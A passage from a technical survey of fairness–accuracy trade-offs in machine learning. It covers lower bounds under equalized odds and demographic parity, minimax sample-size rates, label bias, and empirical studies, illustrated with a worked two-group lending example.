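If the lender may let both rates differ between groups by up to ε, replacing one group's rates with the other's changes accuracy by at most ε times the first group's population share. The bound therefore rises linearly with ε, or in two linear pieces if the smaller limit switches from one group to the other.

In the two-group example, the distances are 0.713 and 0.499. Accuracy is then at most 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.499 = 0.760, so the error rate is at least 0.240, compared with the exact value of 0.262. Subtracting the Bayes error gives an accuracy cost of at least 0.080. The bound weakens quickly as the tolerance ε grows. It no longer shows a positive cost once ε reaches 0.16, although the true cost stays positive until ε reaches 0.342, the larger of the Bayes classifier's two gaps.

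Zhong and Tandon estimated the limits for three datasets, comparing white people with everyone else. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants from Broward County, and the Law School data show whether 4,862 applicants passed the bar exam.

| Dataset | Estimated distances within the two groups | Accuracy limit, exact equalized odds | Accuracy limit, ε = 0.05 | Accuracy limit, no fairness constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
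| COMPAS | 0.312 and 0.336 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.801 |
| Law School | 0.436 and 0.422 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.814 |
| Adult | 0.551 and 0.600 | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.914 |

Zhong and Tandon also trained three kinds of fair classifier and report that the limits closely track the classifiers' test accuracy. This support is weaker than it seems, because they estimated the distances by training small neural networks to separate the distributions. A small network may miss real differences, which would make both the estimated distance and the resulting limit on accuracy too low.

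The COMPAS figures appear inconsistent. The limit without fairness uses an estimated distance of 0.55 between all reoffenders and all others. That distance can exceed the larger within-group distance by at most the difference in racial makeup between reoffenders and non-reoffenders. With the reoffending rate that Chouldechova reported for white defendants, this difference is about 0.07, so the overall distance should be at most about 0.41. Either 0.55 is too high or at least one within-group estimate is too low. The apparent drop from 0.80 to 0.70 is therefore poor evidence of how much fairness reduces accuracy. Even with exact distances, it would be a difference between two upper limits, not a bound on the reduction.

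A more recent bound uses acceptance rates. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, mainly argue that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair, but they also relate the criteria to one another. A group with base rate β has an acceptance rate of β × TPR + (1 − β) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting gives

parity gap = |β₁ − β₂| × |TPR − FPR|.

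A small parity gap therefore means that the classifier hardly distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones. This leads to

error ≥ min(α, 1 − α) × (1 − parity gap/|β₁ − β₂|).

In the two-group example, the best classifier under equalized odds has a parity gap of 0.129. For that gap, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.258 on the error rate, close to the true 0.262. But the lender has to know the parity gap to use the formula. The bound is most useful for a lender that wants to satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity. If it must meet equalized odds exactly and keep the parity gap within 0.05, its error rate is at least 0.39. If it must meet both exactly, its error rate is at least 0.48, which it can achieve by rejecting everyone.

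### One linear program for all three criteria

Solving a linear program gives the exact cost under any of these criteria. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds with one method, for any number of classes and for both group-aware and group-blind classifiers.

Each combination of group and label is treated as its own group. Equalized odds then requires equal acceptance rates for "group 1, would repay" and "group 2, would repay", and likewise for those who would default. The lender doesn't know the labels when it decides, so each applicant counts towards each combination in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. A member of group 1 with a score of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a person who would repay and 0.1 of one who would default.

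The program attaches a price to each constraint, as in the case of parity with several classes. The best classifier adds up these prices, weighted by the applicant's probabilities, and picks the class with the lowest sum of error probability and fairness charge. In the two-group example, the price is 0.253 for the gap in true positive rates and 0.125 for the gap in false positive rates. The Bayes classifier's gaps are 0.342 and 0.128, and

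0.253 × 0.342 + 0.125 × 0.128 = 0.102,

which is the cost found from the geometry. A group-blind lender that sees only the score does far worse. Equal opportunity alone forces it to accept high and low scorers with the same probability, so its cost is 0.32, the same as under parity.

The method doesn't cover criteria such as equal precision, which compare how often acceptances are correct. These criteria condition on the classifier's decision, so their constraints don't have this form.

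A group-aware lender can achieve parity even when its estimated scores are wrong, but it may not achieve equalized odds or equal opportunity. For example, the earlier lender believes low scorers in group 2 have a 0.05 chance of repaying, when the true chance is 0.2. It calculates that accepting only the high scorers gives group 2 a true positive rate of 0.818, so it rejects 6% of the high scorers in group 1 to match. Group 2's actual rate is still 0.529, which leaves a gap of 0.289 that the lender doesn't detect.

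Xian and Zhao prove that their classifier is fair if the estimated probabilities are *multicalibrated*, which roughly means that they are correct on average within many overlapping subsets of people as well as overall. Hardt and colleagues instead measure the true and false positive rates from recorded outcomes, which would expose the lender's mistake if the lender has outcomes for enough people in each group.

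## What a finite sample can show about the trade-off

The exact formulas assume that the distribution of Bayes scores is known. A real lender has only a sample, from which it must estimate the scores and then the adjustments that make its decisions fair. Its error rate has four parts: the Bayes error, the error added by requiring fairness, the error added by inaccurate scores, and the error added by estimating the adjustments from a sample. More data can reduce only the last two. An experiment measures the total and not the separate parts.

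### Estimating the adjustments

Xian and colleagues bounded the last part for their transport algorithm. They take a trained score function as given and assume that it is calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of a group's members with a score of 0.3 have the positive label. The algorithm then needs the features and groups of a further n people, but not their labels, because the transport plan depends only on the distribution of scores.

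Suppose each group has finitely many different scores. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε and a large enough sample, the parity gap exceeds the tolerance by at most a constant times

√(r ln(m/ε)/(npₛ)),

where m is the number of groups, r is the number of different scores in group s, pₛ is that group's population share, and s is whichever group makes the expression largest. The same expression limits how far the error rate exceeds that of the best fair classifier based on these scores.

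If scores vary continuously and there are k classes, the limit on the extra error is a constant times

√(k ln(m/ε)/(npₛ)) + k²/(npₛ).

The second term arises because a transport plan for the sample covers only the scores in that sample. To classify new people, the algorithm turns the plan into boundaries between classes, which can differ from the plan for the few people who lie exactly on a boundary. This hardly matters with two classes, but with the 28 occupations in the biographies dataset, k² is 784. For a group with 5,000 members, the second term is then 0.16 and the first is about 0.07, leaving out constants and logarithms.

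The smallest group usually determines the bound because npₛ is the expected number of people from group s in the sample. Parity compares acceptance rates, so a badly estimated rate in one group creates a gap even if the lender estimates the other groups' rates well.

Suppose the lender samples 10,000 people from two equal groups. Each group has about 5,000 members in the sample, and 1/√5,000 is 0.014. If one group is 5% of the population, it has about 500, and 1/√500 is 0.045, about three times as large. To get 5,000 members of that group by random sampling, the lender would need to sample 100,000 people. It would be cheaper to seek out members of the small group, because the error for that group depends on how many of its members are in the sample.

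In the two-group example, the lender must know what share of group 2 has a score of 0.9 before it can set the odds of its lottery. From a sample of 500 members, its estimate of this share is typically off by about 0.018, which shifts the group's acceptance rate by 0.009. With 5,000 members, the shift is about 0.003.

Small samples from small groups are mainly a problem for parity. The dependence on the smallest group is probably too pessimistic for the error rate. If group 2 is 5% of the population, a mistake of 0.009 in its acceptance rate changes the overall error rate by only 0.05 × 0.009 × 0.6, or about 0.0003.

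Xian and colleagues controlled the parity gap almost exactly in experiments with plenty of data. Some gap remained on tasks with many groups and classes, and they suspect this was mainly because they had too little data.

### Limits on every method

These results give upper bounds on the loss of one algorithm. A *minimax lower bound* shows that, for every method of learning from a sample of n people, the expected loss is at least a certain size on some population in a stated class. The bound has to cover a class because, on any single population, a method that ignores the data and always returns the right classifier for that population would have no loss.

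Chzhen and Schreuder proved such a bound for regression. Let U be the unfairness of the Bayes score, which equals the full cost of parity in squared error. Consider any method that, with high probability, leaves at most a fraction α of this unfairness. For some population in the class, there is a fixed positive probability that its squared distance from the Bayes score is at least the larger of

δₙ and (1 − √α)²U,

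where δₙ is the minimax error for learning the Bayes score without a fairness constraint. They call δₙ the price of statistical estimation and the other term the price of fairness. The proof combines two simple facts. Fair methods are a subset of all methods, so they can't beat δₙ. And no predictor that is fair enough can beat the population cost, however the lender found it. The second term therefore doesn't shrink as n grows.

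Chzhen and Schreuder worked out the rate for a linear model. The outcome is a linear function of p normally distributed features, a constant for the person's group, and normal noise with variance σ². The features have the same distribution in every group. With K groups, δₙ is of order σ²(p + K)/n, and they constructed a fair estimator that matches the combined bound up to a constant factor. To be fair with high probability, the estimator uses a stricter target than α, because the sample may overstate the unfairness of the Bayes score, and a fraction α of the overstated figure would be more than the constraint allows.

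Suppose there are 20 features, σ is 1, and two equal groups have constants of 0.1 and −0.1. Full parity then adds 0.01 to the error, and the estimation term, 22/n, equals 0.01 when n is 2,200. Ignoring constant factors, estimation adds more error than parity in smaller samples and less in larger ones.

In *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model*, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2022) let the coefficients and the average features differ between groups. Estimating d coefficients separately in each of M groups ordinarily gives an error of order dM/n instead of (d + M)/n. With 20 features and five groups, dM/n is four times as large. Their analysis also has separate terms for errors in estimating the groups' average features and population shares, since the fair predictor depends on both.

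Fukuchi and Sakuma consider *consistently fair* methods, whose unfairness falls towards zero at a guaranteed rate as the sample grows. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) uses this restriction in a more general setting, where the lender adjusts the predictions of an ordinary regression. It measures loss relative to the best fair predictor instead of the Bayes score. This excludes the accuracy lost by requiring fairness, so the remaining error can fall to zero.

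A stricter fairness criterion can make learning much slower. *Counterfactual fairness* requires, roughly, that a prediction would have had the same distribution if the person had belonged to another group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) gives each person an ability that is independent of group and can be calculated from their features and group. Changing someone's group means keeping their ability and redrawing their features from the other group. The criterion then amounts to demographic parity among people at each level of ability.

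Suppose predictions are bounded, no single prediction has positive probability, and the distribution of predictions changes at a limited rate as ability changes. Then for every method there is a population on which its expected squared distance from the best fair predictor is at least a constant times n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size. One method achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

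The cube root comes from the need to compare people of similar ability. Suppose the lender divides ability into L bands. Treating everyone in a band alike introduces an error of order 1/L, and estimating distributions from about n/L people per band adds an error of order √(L/n). The two errors balance when L is about n^(1/3), which makes both of order n^(−1/3). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, while halving the estimation error in the linear models takes twice as much.

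Such rates describe how losses shrink as the sample grows, and their constants can be too large for the results to serve as error bars. For example, Generali Lince and colleagues give an explicit upper bound on their method's unfairness. With two groups, predictions between −1 and 1, and a rate-of-change limit of 1, the bound for a sample of a million people is about 1.35, even though unfairness in this setting can never exceed 1.

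### Two populations that need different rules

In classification, it is less obvious how to measure the loss from estimation. A learned classifier may leave a small parity gap and therefore make fewer errors than the best fair classifier. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, correct for this by charging for the gap:

fairness-aware excess risk = error rate − fair error + t × (parity gap − tolerance),

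where t is the multiplier that sets the group thresholds, 0.3 in the two-group example.

This quantity is never negative, but it can be zero for a very unfair classifier. In the two-group example, the Bayes classifier's error is 0.12 below the fair error and its parity gap is 0.4. Since 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, its fairness-aware excess risk under exact parity is zero. The parity gap therefore needs a separate check. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method's gap exceeds the tolerance by at most an amount of order 1/√n. For classifiers that meet the tolerance, the ordinary excess error is at least as large as the fairness-aware excess risk, so a lower bound on the fairness-aware risk is also a lower bound on the ordinary excess error.

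Their lower bound assumes d features that are spread out fairly evenly and scores that are smooth functions of them, with smoothness b. (When b is 1, scores change at a limited rate; higher values mean smoother functions.) It also assumes that the share of people whose scores are within a small distance h of the fair thresholds is of order h^γ, and that γb is at most d. If parity forces the thresholds away from 1/2, the worst-case loss is at least a constant times

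n^(−b(γ+1)/(2b+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

(The paper prints h^(1/γ) as the lower limit on that share, which would contradict its upper limit when γ is above 1. The stated rate requires h^γ.)

The first term is the usual loss from estimating scores and would exist even without a fairness constraint. The second is the loss from not knowing where to put the thresholds. The proof for the second term uses Le Cam's method, which Zhong and Tandon adapted for equalized odds, and compares two populations that are hard to tell apart but need different fair rules.

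In both populations, the groups are equal in size, everyone in group 1 has a score near 3/4, and everyone in group 2 has a score near 1/4. Without a constraint, the lender would accept all of group 1 and none of group 2. Under parity, the best rule is to accept the higher-scoring half of each group.

Each group consists of a large upper cluster, a large lower cluster and a tiny middle cluster with share w. In the first population, group 1's upper cluster contains exactly half of the group, so the lender should reject the middle cluster. In the second population, group 1's upper cluster contains 1/2 − w of the group, so the lender should accept the middle cluster as well. For group 2, the lender should accept the middle cluster in the first population and reject it in the second.

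To find out which population it faces, the lender must distinguish a share of 1/2 from a share of 1/2 − w. This is like telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one, which takes about 1/w² tosses. If w is about 1/√n, the sample is too small to distinguish the two shares reliably, and any method has a substantial chance of treating the middle cluster wrongly in at least one of the populations. The loss is the share of people affected, w, times the distance of their scores from the correct threshold, which is of order w^(1/γ). Substituting w = 1/√n gives the second term.

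The second term is larger than the first only when γ is above 1 + d/(2b), which is 3 for four features and b = 1. At γ = 4 and n = 10,000, the second term is 0.003 and the first is 0.0005, again ignoring constants. At γ = 1, the second term is 0.0001 and the first is 0.05, so having to find fair thresholds makes almost no difference. When γ is high, few people are near the thresholds, which makes ordinary classification easier but gives the lender little information about where the thresholds should be.

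The extra term also disappears when many people have exactly the threshold score. In the two-group example, the parity gap jumps from 0.4 in favor of group 1 to 0.4 in favor of group 2 as t passes 0.3, so even a rough estimate of the gap is enough to find the right t.

Zeng and colleagues simulated a population where the accuracy lost to fairness is known. Two groups of equal size have the same distribution of two features, but scores in group 1 are 0.2 higher for the same features. The researchers' formulas give a Bayes error of 0.364 and a fair error of 0.4, so exact parity raises the error by 0.036. They trained their method on samples of different sizes and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

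| Training sample | Fairness-aware excess risk | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 1,600 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 6,400 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

With 100 people, the loss from estimation is larger than the cost of fairness. With 1,600 it is a sixth of that cost. Anyone who took the whole shortfall in the smallest sample for a cost of fairness would more than double the true figure. (The method also used 1,000 further people for tuning, so the real data requirement is higher.)

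### What can be measured on a real dataset

Nobody knows the Bayes scores of a real population, and if the features are so detailed that no two people share them, noisy labels in a sample look exactly like labels that follow a very intricate rule. If the labels do follow such a rule, the data are noiseless, and a group-aware lender's fair error is only min(p₁, p₂) × |β₁ − β₂|. Without further assumptions, such as smooth scores, no sample can therefore prove that the fair error is higher than this.

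But we can use a sample to put a lower bound on the fair error, because base rates are easy to estimate. In the Adult data that Zhao and Gordon used, women are 32.7% of 45,222 people, and the base rates differ by 0.197. If we treat the data as a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.190 to 0.204. The fair error is therefore at least 0.327 × 0.190 = 0.062, whatever the scores are. As before, this bound is too low to prove that fairness reduces accuracy, since Zhao and Gordon's best network had an error rate of 0.157.

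Any classifier that satisfies parity gives an upper bound on the accuracy cost of parity, but parity is hard to measure precisely when one group is small. For example, a test set might have 2,000 people, with 100 from the smaller group. If a classifier's true acceptance rate is 60% in both groups, the margin of error for the measured parity gap is about 0.10, five times that for the overall error rate, so a classifier with a measured gap of 0.09 could satisfy parity exactly.

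Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, put confidence intervals on the whole trade-off curve. They first estimate the curve with YOTO ("you only train once"), which uses one neural network for the whole range of trade-offs, and then build the intervals from separate calibration data. They tested the approach on Adult, COMPAS, the CelebA face images and the Jigsaw text data, for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity.

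The intervals provide a benchmark for other methods. A result better than the interval allows is unlikely to be real, a result inside it is permissible, and a worse result shows that the method is suboptimal. Across all datasets and criteria, 65% of one post-processing method's results were permissible, 35% were suboptimal, and none were better than the interval allows. Training the original classifier took about 95 minutes, and each of the 40 adjustments took ten minutes.

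Calibration data can show directly how well a trained network performs. The best achievable trade-off is at least that good, which gives one end of such an interval. The data can't show that no better network exists, so the other end needs an assumption about how close the trained network is to the best one. The absence of "unlikely" results is reassuring about this assumption, but it covers only the methods that the researchers tried. The curve covers only a class of neural networks, not every possible classifier.

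A measured curve also depends on which features the classifier uses. Zeng and colleagues predicted income in the Adult data from only age, years of education and weekly working hours. Their error rate was 0.203 at a parity gap of 0.033, while Zhao and Gordon's network had an error rate of 0.166 at a gap of 0.032. The two studies prepared the data differently, but much of the difference in error rate probably comes from the features Zeng and colleagues left out.

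With three features and a target of exact parity, three post-processing methods that find the optimal rule in different ways gave almost the same result.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds with estimated offsets (Zeng and colleagues) | 0.791 | 0.008 |
| Optimal transport (Xian and colleagues) | 0.790 | 0.008 |
| Flipping decisions | 0.790 | 0.007 |
| Penalty based on smoothed densities | 0.784 | 0.039 |
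| Adversarial training | 0.799 | 0.055 |

The agreement suggests that the first three methods are close to the limit for these features. The penalty method was less accurate and less fair than any of them, so the fairness it achieved can't explain its lower accuracy.

### The data or the method

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) named these two sources of loss in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. *Aleatoric discrimination* is inherent in the data distribution, and they measure it by the best performance any model could achieve under fairness constraints with perfect knowledge of the distribution. *Epistemic discrimination* comes from choices in developing the model, and they measure it as the gap between a fair model's accuracy and that limit. In the two-group example under parity, the limit is an error rate of 0.28. The lender who underestimated scores in group 2 had an error rate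 of 0.32, so the epistemic discrimination was 0.04.

Wang and colleagues calculate the limit using David Blackwell's theory of comparing experiments, in which one source of information is at least as good as another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. A classifier's predictions are a noisy version of the features in this sense, so they can use the theory to determine which prediction rates the features allow for each combination of group and label. Accuracy, parity and equalized odds depend only on these rates and on how common each combination is.

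"Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination: Fundamental Limits of Fairness Interventions" found that the best existing methods effectively remove epistemic discrimination on standard tabular datasets, which it also describes as overused. When data had missing values, there was still considerable room for improvement in handling aleatoric discrimination. On a real dataset, though, the limit on accuracy under fairness constraints is itself an estimate.

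The two-group example shows how missing values can matter. Suppose a randomly chosen half of group 2 has missing features, so the lender can only score these people at their group's base rate of 0.34.

| | Bayes error | Fair error, demographic parity | Fair error, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.262 |
| Half of group 2 missing | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.362 |

Under demographic parity, the fair error doesn't change. The lender accepts the remaining high scorers in group 2 and everyone whose features are missing, which gives it the same mix of borrowers as the lottery did. The cost of fairness falls from 0.12 to 0.08 only because the unconstrained lender now makes more errors.

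Under equalized odds, the missing values do much more harm. The lender can't identify good borrowers in group 2 as well as before, so it has to do equally badly in group 1, where it now rejects 65% of the high scorers instead of 35%. The fair error rises by 0.10, while the Bayes error rises by only 0.04. Collecting the missing features would recover this loss, but a better algorithm couldn't.

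## Whether the bounds measure a real loss

In all of these theorems, an error is a decision that differs from the recorded label. The theorems hold for any labels, so a bound calculated from recorded base rates is a correct bound on recorded errors. Whether it also measures a real loss depends on what the records contain. A bank usually knows whether a borrower repaid. A court knows whether the police arrested a defendant again, but not whether the defendant committed another crime. An employer's records may show only whom earlier managers chose to hire.

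### Two views of the trade-off

Many researchers regard the trade-off as a fact about the population. In their view, groups differ in outcomes, or features predict outcomes less well in one group, and no algorithm can change that. Corbett-Davies and colleagues explained racial differences in COMPAS, a commercial score of defendants' risk of reoffending, partly by prior arrests, which are more common among black defendants and predict reoffending. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) has a theorem in which irreducible error in one subgroup forces a trade-off. A second theorem shows that sampling variation alone can make a learned classifier treat subgroups unequally, even where a perfect classifier exists.

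Other researchers think the trade-off often comes from biased labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, complain that their colleagues design fair models because labels are biased, then overlook this bias when they evaluate the models. If race or gender has no bearing on whether people are qualified, a classifier that accepts groups at different rates must misclassify some people in at least one group, and correcting this should make it more accurate. Wick and colleagues consider such independence between label and group a reasonable assumption in many situations, whereas Menon and Williamson had described it as an extreme case.

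Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply this argument to COMPAS. They say that rearrest data magnify racial disparities, and that they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. They conclude that errors measured against rearrests are a bad measure of what society loses through fairness constraints. They also acknowledge that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. Without data on who commits crimes, neither side can check directly whether a fairness constraint makes predictions of actual crime better or worse.

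The disagreement is about the data, because Wick and colleagues call the existing theory sound and say their own conclusions don't apply where their assumptions fail.

### How wrong the labels would have to be

In the two-group example, parity leads the lender to accept half of group 2's low scorers at random. These people are 20% of the population, and according to the records they have a 0.2 chance of repaying. Suppose their true chance is r, and all the other labels are correct. Accepting one of them instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of true errors by (1 − r) − r, so parity changes the true error rate by

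0.2 × (1 − 2r).

| True success rate r | Share of successes that the records miss | True error, unconstrained rule | True error, fair rule | Effect of parity | True error, best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.28 | +0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.35 | 43% | 0.22 | 0.28 | +0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.08 | 0.20 |

The fair rule's error rate stays at 0.28 because tossing a coin is wrong half the time, whatever the odds. The error rate of the unconstrained rule, which rejects all these people, does change.

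Parity causes no true loss here only if the records miss at least 60% of the low scorers in group 2 who would succeed. That is implausible for loan repayments but more plausible if the label is a past manager's opinion. Labels can also overstate a group's success rate. If the true rate for these low scorers were 0.1, parity would add 0.16 to the error rate instead of 0.12.

Parity is also a crude way to correct labels. When r is 0.7, the lender should accept everyone in group 2, which would reduce its error rate from 0.36 to 0.20. The fair rule achieves only half of that reduction. A lender that suspected its records were wrong would do better to correct them, if it could.

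### Simulated bias

Real datasets rarely come with a second, unbiased set of labels, so Wick and colleagues created datasets with both biased and unbiased labels. They generated some data from scratch. For the rest, they treated the recorded two-year reoffending labels in the COMPAS data as correct and produced biased labels from them. In one version, they also removed people from the data until the groups had equal base rates. They then compared ordinary classifiers with three kinds of fair classifier, using ten random datasets or splits in each experiment.

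When scored against the biased labels, the fair classifiers sometimes had lower F-scores than the ordinary one, as in most of the literature. They were more accurate than the ordinary one when scored against the true labels, and their advantage grew with label bias. In the COMPAS data with unequal base rates, enforcing parity reduced true accuracy when label bias was low and improved it only when label bias was severe. The two-group example shows the same pattern, with a break-even point at r = 0.5.

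Wick and colleagues admit their result can look circular, since they assume the truth is fair and then find that fairness helps. They answer that the result wasn't guaranteed, because a random classifier is fair too. According to the NeurIPS (2019) meta-review of their paper, *Unlocking Fairness*, the reviewers accepted it for its ideas despite finding its technical contribution and experiments lacking.

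A second experiment tested *selection bias* by keeping label bias at 20% and making people with positive labels increasingly rare in the protected group's training data. Two of the fair methods enforced parity on the training data, and they overcorrected and favored the protected group. The third method enforced parity on a large unlabeled sample free of selection bias, and its acceptance rates stayed almost equal between the groups. A practical advantage of demographic parity is that a lender can check it without knowing anyone's label.

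### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved exactly when a fairness constraint undoes this kind of damage. In its model, the best classifier accepts the same share of both groups and has the same error rate e everywhere, so base rates are equal. The data on group 1 are correct. In group 2, a share k₊ of people with positive labels and k₋ of those with negative labels stay in the data, and a share m of the positives that stay are recorded as negatives. The lender has unlimited such data and picks the classifier with the fewest recorded errors among those that satisfy equal opportunity on the same data.

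With p₂ for group 2's true population share, the lender finds the truly best classifier if

(1 − p₂)(1 − 2e) + p₂((1 − e)k₊(1 − 2m) − e·k₋) > 0 and

(1 − p₂)(1 − 2e) + p₂((1 − e)k₋ − e·k₊(1 − 2m)) > 0.

If the first condition fails, the lender rejects everyone, and if the second fails, it accepts everyone.

The proof first shows that the constraint allows the best classifier. The bias removes or relabels positives at random, regardless of their features, so the people who still have positive labels are a representative sample of those who should. The best classifier therefore has equal true positive rates even on the biased data. The proof then shows that the lender can't reject all of group 2 without also rejecting all of group 1. Group 1's labels are correct, and rejecting everyone in it causes many recorded errors. The two inequalities require group 1 to be large enough, and its labels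 predictable enough, for those errors to matter.

Suppose the groups are equal in size, the best classifier accepts half of each and is wrong 10% of the time, and the only bias is mislabeling. If the records miss a share m of group 2's successes, the recorded success rate among the group 2 members it accepts is 0.9 × (1 − m), which falls below 1/2 once m exceeds 44%. An unconstrained lender then rejects all of group 2, and its true error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.30. A lender constrained to equal opportunity keeps the best classifier until m reaches 89%. It keeps that classifier for any amount of bias in this model if group 2 is at most a quarter of the population and the classifier's error rate e is below 1/3.

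Equalized odds does not work here. Even if the best classifier makes no true errors, its measured false positive rate is higher in group 2, because it accepts people there whom the records wrongly list as negative. Del Barrio and colleagues recommend equalized odds for data in which past decisions were biased, but they assume that people with the same recorded label have the same distribution of features in both groups. Random mislabeling breaks that assumption, because group 2's recorded negatives include people with the features of good borrowers.

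Blum and Stangl also write that demographic parity fails under both kinds of bias. This is right for missing data. For example, a best classifier that makes no errors might accept half of each group. If half of group 2's positives are missing from the sample, it accepts only a third of the group 2 members who remain. But the claim appears mistaken for mislabeling alone. Changing labels doesn't change anyone's features, so the best classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups, and parity recovers it whenever the first inequality holds. So in the case with equal groups, parity works up to the same 89%. It can also work with missing data if the lender checks acceptance rates on a representative set of unlabeled applicants, as in the third method of Wick and colleagues.

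These results don't contradict the lower bounds, because fairness causes no loss of accuracy on the true labels when the best classifier already treats the groups alike. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to arbitrary data distributions and classes of classifiers, but still under the assumption that the most accurate classifier in the class is fair. In the two-group example with correct labels, the most accurate classifier is unfair, so the constraint only adds errors.

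The theorem also assumes that the mislabeling is random. In the example with r = 0.7, the records miss successes only among low scorers. The unconstrained rule then has a recorded true positive rate of 0.53 in group 2, but the actual rate is 0.24, so the recorded gap between the groups is just over half of the actual gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found something similar in an experiment with CelebA face images, where a model marks regions of a picture. As label corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups seemed to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0%, but when measured on clean labels it grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

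### Less informative features

The labels can be correct and the trade-off still be partly a product of the data. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that there is no label bias, but that the features of a disadvantaged group are a noisier measure of its members' abilities. They call the ease of telling positives from negatives in a group its *separability*, and measure it by *Chernoff information*. If P₀ and P₁ are the feature distributions of people with negative and positive labels, this is

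C = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u,

where the sum is over all x and the minimum is over u between 0 and 1. The best classifier's error rate is at most e^(−C), so higher values mean easier classification. (Here e is the base of natural logarithms.)

Dutta and colleagues proved that, if positives and negatives are equally common in each group, the best classifiers satisfy equal opportunity if and only if separability is equal across groups. When it is unequal, meeting the constraint makes the classifier worse for at least one group. They measure accuracy and fairness by exponents like C instead of actual error rates, which makes the theory tractable but approximate.

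The paper's example uses normally distributed exam scores with variance 1. In group 1, the average score is 0 for people with negative labels and 4 for people with positive labels. In group 2, the averages are 1 and 4. The Chernoff information is 2 in group 1 and 9/8 in group 2. The best pass marks are halfway between the averages, at 2 and 2.5. (The paper prints 1.5 for group 2, which doesn't match its own distributions.) To equalize opportunity without changing group 1's pass mark, the examiner lowers group 2's to 2.

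Dutta and colleagues then suppose the examiner collects a second, independent feature for group 2, with averages of 1 and 2 and the same variance. We can convert their exponents to error rates in group 2.

| Features for group 2 | Chernoff information | Error, best rule | Exponent, fair rule | Error, fair rule | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam only | 1.125 | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.024 |
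| Exam and second feature | 1.25 | 0.057 | 0.68 | 0.073 | 0.016 |

The second feature makes the fair rule more accurate and cuts the accuracy lost to fairness by a third. A new feature increases separability exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. As with missing data, the loss is real for anyone who has to decide now, but better information can reduce it.

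(With groups of equal size, using one pass mark of about 2.32 for everyone also equalizes opportunity and adds only 0.004 to the overall error rate, compared with 0.012 for lowering group 2's alone. But it makes group 1 worse off, which Dutta and colleagues wanted to avoid.)

Dutta and colleagues also proved that there is always an "ideal" distribution for the disadvantaged group under which the fair classifier is the most accurate one. In the example, it is group 1's distribution. This theorem is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it sounds, because it shows that such a distribution exists but not that it describes the group's real abilities. They also note that the distribution isn't unique. Anyone who measures accuracy against it needs a separate reason to believe it is the right one.

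### Small costs in public policy

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured the accuracy lost to fairness in four programs that can help only a limited number of people. Three came from work with governments, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers.

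| Program | Predicted outcome | Base rate | Places | Groups | p-value for change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 0.12 | 500 | Race | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Violation within a year | 0.43 | 500 | Neighborhood income | 0.47 |
| School support, El Salvador | Student drops out | 0.25 | 10,000 | Age for grade | 0.71 |
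| Classroom crowdfunding | Project misses its funding goal | 0.24 | 1,000 | School poverty | 0.83 |

The researchers wanted equal *recall* (the true positive rate), so their criterion was equal opportunity. They measured accuracy by *precision*, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome. Before adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people in the jail data, and disparities reached 250% in the school data. Group-specific thresholds substantially reduced these disparities, and precision on later data changed by no more than one percentage point in any program.

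With five to ten test periods per program, a high p-value can't prove that there is no loss of accuracy, but an upper limit of one percentage point on the loss is still informative. The finding is compatible with the theorems, partly because equal opportunity has no lower bound based on base rates. The differences in base rates that reduce accuracy under parity therefore need not matter here.

The fixed number of places matters even more. In the two-group example, suppose the lender can make loans to only 20% of applicants. High scorers are 40% of the population and all equally likely to repay, so the lender can choose among them to satisfy equal opportunity, or even demographic parity, with a precision of 0.90. Equal opportunity does not lower precision until the lender can fund more than 28% of applicants. At 40%, it forces the lender to replace some high scorers with low scorers, and precision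 falls to 0.75.

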